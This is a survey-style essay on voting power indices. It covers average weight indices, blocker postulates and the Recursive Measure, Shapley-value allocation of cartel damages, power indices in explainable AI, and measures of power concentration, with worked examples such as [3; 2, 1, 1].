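All five give the same values in [2; 2, 1, 1] as in its dual, [3; 2, 1, 1], because a rule and its dual have the same possible weights and differ only in the quota. So they also satisfy self-duality for three voters. The third version gives the Shapley–Shubik values here, although it doesn't use critical positions or a voting order.

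The averages pass the accepted criteria. Relabelling the voters relabels every set of weights, so the average is symmetric. Every set of weights sums to 1, so the average does too. If one voter dominates another without being dominated in return, the first is heavier in every set of weights and therefore in the average.

Averaging over all the weights that represent a voting rule does not guarantee the null player property. In [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], the last voter never affects the outcome but can have a small positive weight without changing the rule, so the average gives that voter 1/16. Kaniovski and Kurz therefore allow only weights that are zero for null players, which gives the first three voters 1/3 each.

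With these indices, a body can use its members' power values as their votes without changing the rule, because an average of valid weights is itself a valid set of weights. The familiar indices lack this property. In [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], for example, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the first voter 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If these were the weights, the first voter, who loses alone, would weigh as much as the other three, who win together.

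Kaniovski and Kurz illustrate this with the Austrian parliament elected in 2013, where six parties had 52, 47, 40, 24, 11 and 9 seats and a majority required 92. The second and third parties together had only 87. If seats were allocated in proportion to the Shapley–Shubik index, the parties would have 67, 49, 49, 6, 6 and 6, and the second and third could pass a law by themselves. If seats were allocated in proportion to the average weight index, they would have 63, 44, 44, 11, 11 and 11, and the same coalitions would win as before. These rounded numbers add up to one seat too many, but taking a seat from the largest party does not change which coalitions win.

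### Accept them or add an axiom

The averages satisfy symmetry, efficiency, the null player property and local monotonicity. Kurz argues that critics of the Public Good Index must either accept these averages as reasonable or name another essential axiom.

Kaniovski and Kurz recommend the averages for bodies, such as companies, whose members receive votes in return for contributions to a common fund. If each member's expected share of the fund equals its contribution, nobody wants to redistribute the votes. But their recommendation assumes that a member can expect a share equal to its average weight, and they offer no model of bargaining that leads to that share.

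The dilemma remains even if we require an index to cover every simple game, though the averages exist only for weighted games. An index that uses average weights for weighted games and the Shapley–Shubik index for all others would still have all four properties.

The alternative is to name the missing axiom, and the donation postulate is a candidate because the averages violate it. In [13; 9, 4, 3, 2, 1], the largest voter's average weight index rises from 0.518 to 0.535 when it gives one vote to the second largest. The averages also violate the bloc postulate. In [37; 25, 20, 17, 15, 9, 6, 2, 1], the two smallest voters have 0.0283 and 0.006 separately but only 0.0281 as a bloc. The averages violate the bicameral postulate too, because adding a blocker to [3; 2, 1, 1] raises the ratio of A's average weight index to B's from 3.1 to 3.8. Kaniovski and Kurz concede that their indices have "nothing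 to recommend in this department". But the normalised Banzhaf index also violates the donation and bloc postulates, and Shapley–Shubik violates the bicameral one, so each of these axioms would rule out a familiar index along with the averages.

The averages only summarise the weights that could have produced a rule. They give no account of power, since none of them counts events in which a voter changes an outcome or receives something. Machover's demand that an index of relative influence come from a meaningful measure of absolute influence would exclude them. But this demand would not be an axiom of the kind Kurz asks for, because one cannot check it by looking at the numbers an index assigns.

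### How powerful can the largest voter be?

Kurz therefore suggests looking at how indices behave in general as well as at formal axioms. For example, in *The Power of the Largest Player* he works out the highest share of power that a voter who is not a dictator can get.

| Index | Highest share below 1, with n voters | With ten voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | (n − 1)/n | 90.0% |
| Normalised Banzhaf | (2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1)/(2<sup>n−1</sup> + n − 2) | 98.3% |
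| Johnston | 1 − 1/2<sup>n−1</sup> | 99.8% |
| Public Good, Deegan–Packel, nucleolus, smallest whole-number weights | 1/2 | 50% |

The first three indices reach their limits in a rule where the largest voter can pass a proposal alone and all the others can pass one together. With three voters, this rule is [2; 2, 1, 1].

The Public Good Index gives at most one half to any voter who is not a dictator. If the largest voter cannot win alone, each minimal winning coalition that contains it has at least one other member, so it never has more memberships than the others combined. If it can win alone, it belongs to only one minimal winning coalition, and since it is not a dictator, there is at least one other minimal winning coalition without it. Unlike the other indices, the nucleolus gives a value of 1 to a voter who is the only blocker, as A is in [3; 2, 1, 1].

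Indices can differ widely on the same company. Suppose one shareholder has 49 votes, 51 others have one vote each, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The large shareholder can pass it with any two of the others, but without the large shareholder, all 51 others must agree. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the large shareholder 94 per cent of the power, the normalised Banzhaf index almost 100 per cent, and the Public Good Index 33 per cent.

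Kurz concludes that the indices in the last row of the table are unsuitable for applications that have to distinguish between different degrees of power for a large player. Leech's criteria for British companies would exclude them, because he expected the index of a shareholder with more than 30 per cent to almost always be close to 1. This test is clearer than most postulates, since people can have an opinion on whether such a shareholder controls a company, but it does not help in choosing among the first three indices.

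Kurz also groups the average weight and average representation indices with those whose limit is one half as the number of voters grows. This is true only of the versions without the restriction on null players. With the restriction, A keeps 11/18 in [3; 2, 1, 1] however many null players join.

### When a few voters have almost all the power

In another example, Kurz considers a large body in which a few voters, k in number, have almost all the power. He asks whether there is a rule for those k voters alone that gives them nearly the same values.

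Noga Alon and Paul Edelman proved in 2010 that such a small rule exists for the normalised Banzhaf index. Their proof constructs it by letting a group of the k powerful voters win if the proposal would pass in more than half of the ways the remaining voters could divide. In Kurz's improved version of the theorem, if the remaining voters have a share ε of the power, the values in the two rules differ in total by at most (2k + 2)ε.

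If two voters have 99 per cent of the normalised Banzhaf power, their values must therefore be close to those in a rule for two voters, where either each has half or one has everything. So no voting body, however large, can give two voters close to 75 and 25 per cent and the rest almost nothing. Kurz proves that the differences from this target always add up to at least 1/8, and a computer search found that they add up to at least 0.378 in every simple game with up to eleven voters.

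He obtains similar theorems for the Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices, leaves the question open for the Shapley–Shubik index, and proves that no such theorem holds for the Johnston index. The difference appears in a rule from the family he uses in that proof, where A can pass a proposal alone and B can pass one with a majority of 101 small voters.

| Index (values in per cent) | A | B | 101 small voters together |
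| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnston | 75.0 | 21.1 | 3.9 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 24.9 | 8.3 | 66.8 |

As the number of small voters grows, their combined Johnston value approaches zero, and the values of A and B approach 75 and 25 per cent. No rule for two voters can give A and B those values. The Johnston index assigns the small voters so little because B usually has more small voters on its side than it needs. None of them is then critical, so B gets all the credit for the coalition.

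It is hard to say which behaviour is right. B can do nothing without the small voters, so a combined share of 4 per cent for them seems too low, but few people would say that they have two thirds of the power when A can pass anything alone. Kurz admits that this example is harder to grasp than the one about the largest player, and suggests that researchers check which of these effects they can observe in practice.

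### Extensions and elegance

Kurz also considers whether an index extends beyond voting. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf formulas and the nucleolus apply to all cooperative games, but he knew of no such extension for the Public Good Index. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf also extend to decisions with more than two outcomes. He thinks an idea that works for many structures is probably meaningful in some way, but that this does not show what purpose it serves.

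This filter also depends on how much work researchers have done so far. Three years later Kurz extended the Public Good Index to games with several levels of approval, so an index that fails the filter now may pass it later.

Elegance is a similar consideration. Suppose a few large voters keep their weights while the remaining votes are split among more and more small voters. The large voters' Shapley–Shubik values then approach fixed limits, whatever the relative sizes of the small voters. This holds for the Banzhaf index only under further assumptions about those sizes, which Kurz finds less beautiful.

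If the weights sum to 1, the absolute differences between the weights and the nucleolus add up to at most twice the largest weight, divided by the smaller of q and 1 − q, where q is the quota. With a simple majority and no voter above 1 per cent, the total difference is at most 4 per cent. Kurz adds that arguing for theories from their beauty has failed badly in physics.

He also rejects choosing an index because its inventor is famous or because convenient software exists for it. Holler, taking up a conjecture of the game theorist Reinhard Selten, suspected that an inventor's fame influences which indices people use. Convenient software for the nucleolus is scarce.

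### Designing an index to order

If the accepted properties allow so many indices, the best one for a given purpose may not have been proposed yet. Kurz looks for gaps among the proposed indices by sorting them according to which coalitions they count and how they credit the members. A shift-minimal coalition is a minimal winning coalition that loses if any member is replaced by a weaker outsider.

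| Coalitions counted | Each member gets full credit | Members divide one unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning | König–Bräuninger | No published name |
| Winning, crediting only critical voters | Banzhaf | Johnston |
| Minimal winning | Public Good | Deegan–Packel |
| Shift-minimal | Shift index | Shift–Deegan–Packel |

The Shapley–Shubik index also counts critical positions but weights them by coalition size, and Kurz notes that one could do the same in the other rows. For minimal winning coalitions, this produces a family that contains the Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices. Felsenthal's index is the limit of this family as the weights fall more and more steeply with coalition size. Every member of the family has x = 1/4, because the minimal winning coalitions of [3; 2, 1, 1] have the same size, while y can take any value between 0 and 1/2. Gaps in such a scheme are therefore easy to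 fill, and filling one is little evidence that the resulting index measures power.

A more systematic way is to state the desired properties and have a computer search for an index that has them. Kurz considers integer linear programming the right tool for this. He and Freixas used it to search for the smallest Banzhaf share that prevents reversals, considering only mixtures of known indices to keep the search manageable. Mixtures with the Shift index needed an even larger Banzhaf share than mixtures with the Public Good Index.

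Kurz's ultimate aim is to search among all possible indices using only a list of properties. For three voters, the problem can be solved by hand. Symmetry, positivity, efficiency, the null player property and local monotonicity allow x and y to be anything from 0 to 1/3, so a computer search also needs a goal. If the goal is to make voters as equal as possible, x and y are both 1/3, and a blocker has no more power than anyone else. If the goal is to favour the strongest voter, both are 0, and B and C have no power in [3; 2, 1, 1], even though A needs one of them to pass anything.

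## 2017 to 2026: postulates about blockers and criteria made for one use

An index can have all the properties that theorists broadly accept and still give a blocker no more power than anyone else. In response, the political scientist Arash Abizadeh and the mathematician Adrian Vetta have proposed postulates about blockers that they intend for every voting rule. Other researchers have stopped looking for criteria that suit all uses of a power index and instead work out what a single use requires, such as dividing the damages a cartel owes.

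### A measure that shares the credit

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, require a measure both to capture what voting power means and to satisfy reasonable postulates. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* explains that they require both because postulates can only rule measures out, so if several measures satisfy them, the choice must rest on the concept behind each.

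Abizadeh and Vetta base their own concept of power on causation. When three voters decide by majority and all vote yes, no voter could have changed the result alone, so the Penrose–Banzhaf measure doesn't count this division towards anyone's power. Abizadeh and Vetta object that the three votes passed the proposal, so each voter helped cause the result. They reject the reply that only the group caused it, because a group can hardly cause something that none of its members contributed to.

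Their Recursive Measure therefore gives partial credit. In each division, meaning a complete pattern of yes and no votes, a voter i gets a score α<sub>i</sub>:

- The score is 1 if i could have reversed the result by switching sides.
- The score is 0 if i is on the losing side.
- Otherwise, let one voter on the winning side switch in every way that leaves the result unchanged. The score is the average of i's scores in the resulting divisions.

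If L(D) is the set of divisions that result from D in this way, the third case and the measure itself are

$$\alpha_i(D)=\frac{1}{|L(D)|}\sum_{D'\in L(D)}\alpha_i(D'),\qquad RM_i=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{D}\alpha_i(D)$$

In the unanimous vote of three, any one voter can switch, which gives three possible divisions of two against one. Each voter is decisive in the two divisions where someone else switched, so each scores 2/3. The table shows all the scores in [3; 2, 1, 1].

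| Who votes yes | Result | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | passes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | fails | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When all three vote yes, either B or C can switch without defeating the proposal. B is decisive if C switches and on the losing side if B switches, so B's score is the average of 1 and 0. When nobody votes yes, any one of the three can switch without changing the outcome, and A's score is the average of 0, 1 and 1. Dividing each column's total by eight gives 5/6 (0.83) for A and 17/48 (0.35) each for B and C. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts only the scores of 1, which gives 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

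One can also read a voter's score for a division as a probability. If randomly chosen members of the winning side switch one at a time, as long as the result stays the same, the score is the chance that the voter is decisive at some point in the process. The process stops only when everyone left on the winning side is decisive, so the scores for each division add up to at least 1, and so do the voters' values.

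This makes the measure very different from a chance of deciding the outcome. If an odd number n of voters decide by simple majority, each has a Recursive Measure of (n + 1)/2n, which is 2/3 with three voters, 0.505 with 101, and almost 1/2 with a million and one. The corresponding Penrose–Banzhaf values are 0.5, 0.08 and 0.0008. On the Recursive Measure, a dictator has only twice the power of one voter in an electorate of a million, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a single vote matters less as the electorate grows. It is consistent with the concept, though, because a voter on the winning side of a close vote contributes to the result in full, however many others do the same.

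### Five postulates about blockers

Below, g<sub>i</sub>(v) is voter i's power under the rule v, g<sub>I</sub>(v<sub>I</sub>) is the power of a bloc I after its members merge, and g<sub>d</sub> is the power of a dictator. g<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> is the part of voter i's power that comes from divisions in which i votes yes, and g<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> is the rest.

- Strong subadditivity: if a bloc contains a blocker, its power is at most the sum of its members' powers before the merger, so g<sub>I</sub>(v<sub>I</sub>) ≤ Σ g<sub>i</sub>(v).
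- Weak subadditivity: the same holds if every member of the bloc is a blocker.
- Strong minimum power: if b is a blocker and S is any winning coalition, then g<sub>b</sub>(v) ≥ g<sub>d</sub>/|S|.
- Weak minimum power: the same holds if every member of S is a blocker.
- Added blocker: if a new voter joins whose consent every proposal needs, and nothing else changes, the ratio of g<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> to g<sub>j</sub><sup>+</sup> stays the same for any two of the old voters.

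Each postulate also has a mirror version for a voter who can pass any proposal alone, as A can in [2; 2, 1, 1]. Such a voter can prevent a proposal from being defeated, just as a veto player can prevent one from passing. In the mirror version of the added-blocker postulate, the ratio of g<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> to g<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup> must stay the same.

Abizadeh and Vetta accept that a bloc can have more power than the sum of its members' powers. In [2; 1, 1, 2, 2, 2], each voter with one vote has a Shapley–Shubik value of 1/20, for a total of 1/10. If the two merge, the bloc can pass any proposal alone, like the three larger voters, and its value is 1/4. But they expect the sum to be a limit when the bloc contains a blocker. Members of a bloc lose the freedom to vote against each other, and when the bloc votes no, the other members add nothing because the blocker's vote alone defeats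 the proposal.

They argue that a blocker should have a minimum power because the members of a winning coalition S can act together as a dictator. A blocker in S is at least as powerful as any other member, so it should have at least the average share of a dictator's power.

Both the minimum-power and the added-blocker postulates revise conditions that Felsenthal and Machover published in 1998. Their blocker's share postulate requires a blocker's share of the total power to be at least 1/|S| for every winning coalition S. The normalised Banzhaf index violates this postulate in [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the game in which the largest voter gains by giving a vote away. That voter is a blocker and can win with the second voter alone, so the postulate requires its share to be at least 1/2, but the index gives it 9/19.

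The Recursive Measure also violates the blocker's share postulate. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that this does not count against the measure, because the postulate concerns what a vote is worth to a briber. A briber who knows nothing about the voters' views would pay for the smallest winning coalition, and a blocker belongs to every such coalition. They accept the postulate for expected payoff but not for power, so they compare a blocker's power with a dictator's instead of with the total power of all voters.

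Felsenthal and Machover's version of the added-blocker postulate, the one-member case of their bicameral postulate, applied to a voter's whole power, and they used it to reject the Shapley–Shubik index. Abizadeh and Vetta apply it separately to the yes and no parts of a voter's power. This revision changes nothing for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index, because the two parts are always equal under both.

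### Where the classical measures fail

| Postulate | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong subadditivity | fails | fails | passes |
| Weak subadditivity | fails | passes | passes |
| Strong minimum power | fails | passes | passes |
| Weak minimum power | fails | passes | passes |
| Added blocker | passes | fails | passes |

A committee of three that decides unanimously is enough to show all four Penrose–Banzhaf failures. Every member is a blocker and has a value of 1/4. If the three merge, the bloc is a dictator with a value of 1, which is more than their combined 3/4. Each member should have at least a third of a dictator's power but has only a quarter. The relative gap grows with the size of the committee. With ten members, the value is 1/512, but the postulate requires at least 1/10.

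In [3; 2, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik index gives A and B a total of 5/6. Since A is a blocker, the strong subadditivity postulate limits a bloc of A and B to 5/6, but the index gives the bloc 1 because it can pass anything alone. The index also fails the added-blocker postulate in this game, where adding a blocker raises the ratio of A's value to B's from 4 to 5.

### How much the score proves

Abizadeh and Vetta count these results in favour of the Recursive Measure. But they proposed both the measure and the tests, so the reasons for each test matter more than how many tests the measure passes.

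The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails the four postulates for the same reason. If every member of a winning coalition is a blocker, merging them creates a dictator, so weak subadditivity requires their powers to add up to at least a dictator's power. Because the members have identical roles, this requirement is equivalent to the weak minimum-power postulate. The strong versions include the weak ones, so a measure that fails this requirement fails all four postulates.

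Defenders of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure also accept that fact. For committees that decide by unanimity, the postulates require the members' power to total at least 1, but someone who measures influence has a reason to reject this requirement. The members could act together as a dictator only by agreeing first, and the measure concerns voters who have not agreed. In Machover's two committees of seven, the Recursive Measure gives each member 0.15 under unanimity and 0.57 under majority rule, a ratio of about four, compared with twenty on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

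The subadditivity argument is also weakest in this committee. Abizadeh and Vetta use the unanimous committee of three to explain why a bloc may reasonably have more power than its members had in total. Each member is decisive only when the other two vote alike, so the members lose little by giving up the freedom to disagree, and the bloc always gets its way. They then use the same committee to show that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure violates the version for blockers.

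Strong subadditivity rules out nearly every efficient index. In [3; 2, 1, 1], it requires A and B to have the whole unit of power between them, because together they become a dictator. That leaves nothing for C, and the same argument applied to A and C leaves nothing for B. Any efficient index that gives some power to every voter who can affect the outcome therefore fails, including the Shapley–Shubik index.

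The Recursive Measure and the Shapley–Shubik index fail the original version of the added-blocker postulate, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure passes. For example, adding a blocker to [3; 2, 1, 1] changes the Recursive Measure of A from 0.83 to 0.54 and that of B from 0.35 to 0.21, so the ratio between them rises from 2.35 to 2.58.

There is an independent reason for the revision. The new voter can defeat proposals but cannot help to pass them, which changes the importance of yes votes and no votes, and voters depend on the two to different degrees. Felsenthal and Machover had seen no mechanism that could favour one old voter over another. Partial credit provides one, but only for those who already accept partial credit. The blocker postulates therefore add little to the dispute between the Recursive Measure and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which is about whether power means contributing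 to a result or being able to change it.

The Recursive Measure does better on older postulates by other authors. It satisfies the dominance and donation postulates, and a bloc always has at least as much power as its strongest member had. However, the paper that proposes the measure rewrites the quarrel postulate. Under its rule, two members who quarrel can achieve no more by voting together than the more useful of them could achieve while the other voted the opposite way. If B and C quarrel in [3; 2, 1, 1], A can pass proposals alone and both B and C lose all their power, so neither gains from the quarrel.

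### Dividing the damages of a cartel

The intended use of an index can justify criteria that the meaning of the word "power" alone does not. Firms that fix prices together are jointly liable in the European Union, so a customer can sue any one of them for the whole damage. The firm that pays can then recover part of the money from the others. A 2014 directive requires each firm's share to reflect its "relative responsibility for the harm caused", but does not specify how to calculate it.

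Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, proposed using the Shapley value to allocate cartel damages. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, derive it from an account of responsibility by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this account, a firm is responsible for harm if it was at fault, its act caused the harm, and the faulty aspect of the act was relevant to causing it. In an antitrust case, this means comparing the price the customer paid with the price they would have paid if the firm had refused to join the cartel.

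Let v(S) be the damage the customer would have suffered if only the firms in S had colluded. The table gives the conditions on a division of the actual damage, v(N), and the reason for each condition.

| Condition | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Null player | A firm that never made a difference to the damage did not cause it. |
| Marginality | A firm's part should depend only on how much its membership added to the damage. |
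| Symmetry | Firms whose membership had the same effects are equally responsible. |
| Efficiency | The firms have to pay the whole compensation between them. |
| Linearity | The division should not depend on the currency, on interest, or on whether a court treats several damages together or separately. |

Shapley's and Young's theorems then leave only the Shapley value. Voting theorists found efficiency and additivity, which is part of linearity, the hardest conditions to justify. Efficiency fits here because a court has ordered a fixed payment, so the shares must add up to the full amount. Additivity fits because damages are amounts of money, and adding two such amounts gives another amount of damages, whereas adding two voting rules does not give a voting rule.

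*Simple Voting Games and Cartel Damage Proportioning* (2021) works through a cartel of three firms, in which firms 1 and 2 sell close substitutes and firm 3 sells something more distinct. The cartel overcharges a customer of firm 1 by about 37.50 per unit. The overcharge would have been 28.20 if only firms 1 and 2 had colluded, 1.67 if only firms 1 and 3 had, and 0.73 if only firms 2 and 3 had. The Shapley value assigns firm 1 46.0 per cent of the responsibility, firm 2 44.7 and firm 3 9.3. An equal split and the usual rules based on sales, revenue or profit assign firm 1 at most a third, although it sold the product and its rivalry with firm 2 had kept the price down.

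Courts rarely have the data to estimate such amounts. The 2021 article therefore replaces each damage amount with 1 if it is significant and 0 if it is not, which turns the cartel into a simple game. In this case, a group of firms causes significant harm if and only if it includes firms 1 and 2, so the Shapley–Shubik index assigns them 50 per cent each and firm 3 nothing. The differences from the full calculation add up to 18.6 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for the best of the usual rules.

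The five conditions determine how to divide the payment but not which inputs to use. Two experts who accept all five can still reach different results if they disagree about what prices a smaller cartel would have charged.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) treats blame similarly. It first assigns a group of agents a degree of blame for an outcome, then divides that total among them using Young's conditions, which again lead to the Shapley value.

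### Explaining the output of a model

Researchers in explainable AI use power indices to show which inputs influenced a machine-learning model. They treat each input feature as a player, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lists seven principles for choosing an index and tests four indices: the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, the Owen value and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is the change in the output when one feature is removed and all the others stay, v(N) − v(N without i).

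| Principle | Requirement | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Owen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry | Features with identical roles get equal scores | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Null player | A feature without any effect gets zero | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak anonymity | Renaming the features changes nothing else | yes | yes | yes | yes |
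| Success | Some feature gets a score other than zero, unless v is always zero | strictly monotone | monotone | monotone | monotone |
| Counterfactuality | A score has the same sign as the leave-one-out change | yes | strictly monotone | strictly monotone | strictly monotone |
| Quantitative counterfactuality | A score equals the leave-one-out change | yes | no | no | no |

In a monotone game, adding a feature never lowers the value, and in a strictly monotone game it always raises it. An entry marked with either term means that the index meets the principle in games of that kind but not in all games. The Owen value fails symmetry because it also depends on how the features are grouped, and two features with identical roles in the game can belong to different groups.

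Models are often not monotonic, so a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel out. Naudot and colleagues give an example in which the output is 1 if only feature 1 is present or if only features 2 and 3 are, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives every feature zero, although all three affect the output, so it violates Success. In voting, the Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf measures always satisfy Success, because an extra supporter never defeats a proposal.

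Counterfactuality is a poor fit for voting. A yes-or-no rule has only two values, so with two or more voters its value cannot rise with each additional supporter. If three voters decide by majority, the proposal still passes when any one of them leaves the full coalition, so each leave-one-out score is zero and counterfactuality requires every index to give all three voters zero power. On simple games, leave-one-out is the same as the Tijs index, which gives power only to blockers.

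No index can satisfy all seven principles, because quantitative counterfactuality restates the leave-one-out formula, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge, and leave-one-out is not efficient. A user of a model might ask how to divide the output among all the features, or what would happen without one of them, and the list combines principles for both questions. A user who has decided which question to ask can choose an index and ignore the principles for the other.

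They also apply the indices to groups of features, where the same results hold, and to the number of features present. In the latter case, the Shapley value is the average change in the output when one more feature joins. In [3; 2, 1, 1], it gives 0 for the first supporter, 2/3 for the second and 1/3 for the third. These values show how many supporters a proposal needs, but not who has power.

### How concentrated power is

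Some uses need one number for a whole voting rule. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) begins with the example of the UN Security Council, where a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent member under the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times under the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times under the Deegan–Packel index. Critics and supporters of the Council can therefore cite different indices.

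Abe proposes four axioms for a measure of concentration:

- Requiring everybody's consent and letting any one voter pass a proposal are equally concentrated.
- A unanimous committee of two is half as concentrated as a dictatorship.
- Null players make no difference.
- A rule's concentration is an average over its minimal winning coalitions, which counts combinations of coalitions more heavily the more their members overlap.

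The sum of the squared Deegan–Packel values is, up to a constant, the only measure that satisfies all four and is not always zero. In [3; 2, 1, 1] it is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 3/8. For the Security Council it is 0.081, not far above the 0.067 for a council with fifteen equal members.

The axioms do not settle the dispute that Abe begins with. The sum of the squared Shapley–Shubik values satisfies all of them except the averaging axiom. For the Security Council, this sum is 0.193. Someone who thinks that coalitions with surplus members matter for power has no reason to average over minimal winning coalitions alone, and will consider power in the Council far more concentrated than Abe does.

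### When the purpose brings more information

Some uses add information to the voting rule and so need new axioms. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues extend Felsenthal's index to voters who have already formed alliances. The smallest winning coalitions of alliances are equally likely, and each divides the prize equally among its alliances. Within each alliance, the smallest groups of members that can complete the coalition share what the alliance receives.

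In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the three small voters get nothing under Felsenthal's index. If they form an alliance, any two of A, B and the alliance can win, so each gets a third, and the small voters get a ninth each.

One of the axioms requires the members of an alliance to receive together what the alliance would receive as a single voter. This makes sense if alliances negotiate as units, but has no meaning where there are no alliances. Another requires the index to match Felsenthal's when there are no alliances, so anyone who doubts his index can doubt this extension of it for the same reasons. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues write that different contexts may need different indices.

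*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) gives each coalition a number, its cohesion, for how easily it can form. In its version of the Banzhaf measure, a coalition's probability is proportional to its cohesion or to a power of it. Suppose A and B refuse to work together in [3; 2, 1, 1]. Coalitions containing both then have cohesion 0, and all others have cohesion 1. A is critical in one of the two possible coalitions that contain it, C in one of three, and B in none, so their values are 1/2, 1/3 and 0. One axiom requires that multiplying every cohesion number by the same factor change nothing, which follows from the numbers' intended meaning.

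### What a purpose can justify

These lists are longer than the list of conditions that all power theorists accept, but their length does not determine whether they single out an index. No index satisfies all seven principles for explaining models, whereas exactly one satisfies the conditions for cartel damages. The cartel conditions all address the same question, and the law provides both a sum to divide and a reason to divide it by causal contribution.

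The case for additivity also depends on who makes the division. A court can adopt it as a rule, because the court decides what each firm pays and wants that total to be the same whether it hears two damage claims together or separately. Voters who bargain over two prizes make the division themselves, so additivity would be a prediction that each voter gets the same total whether they bargain over the prizes together or in turn. That prediction could easily fail, because voters could trade support on one prize for a larger share of the other.
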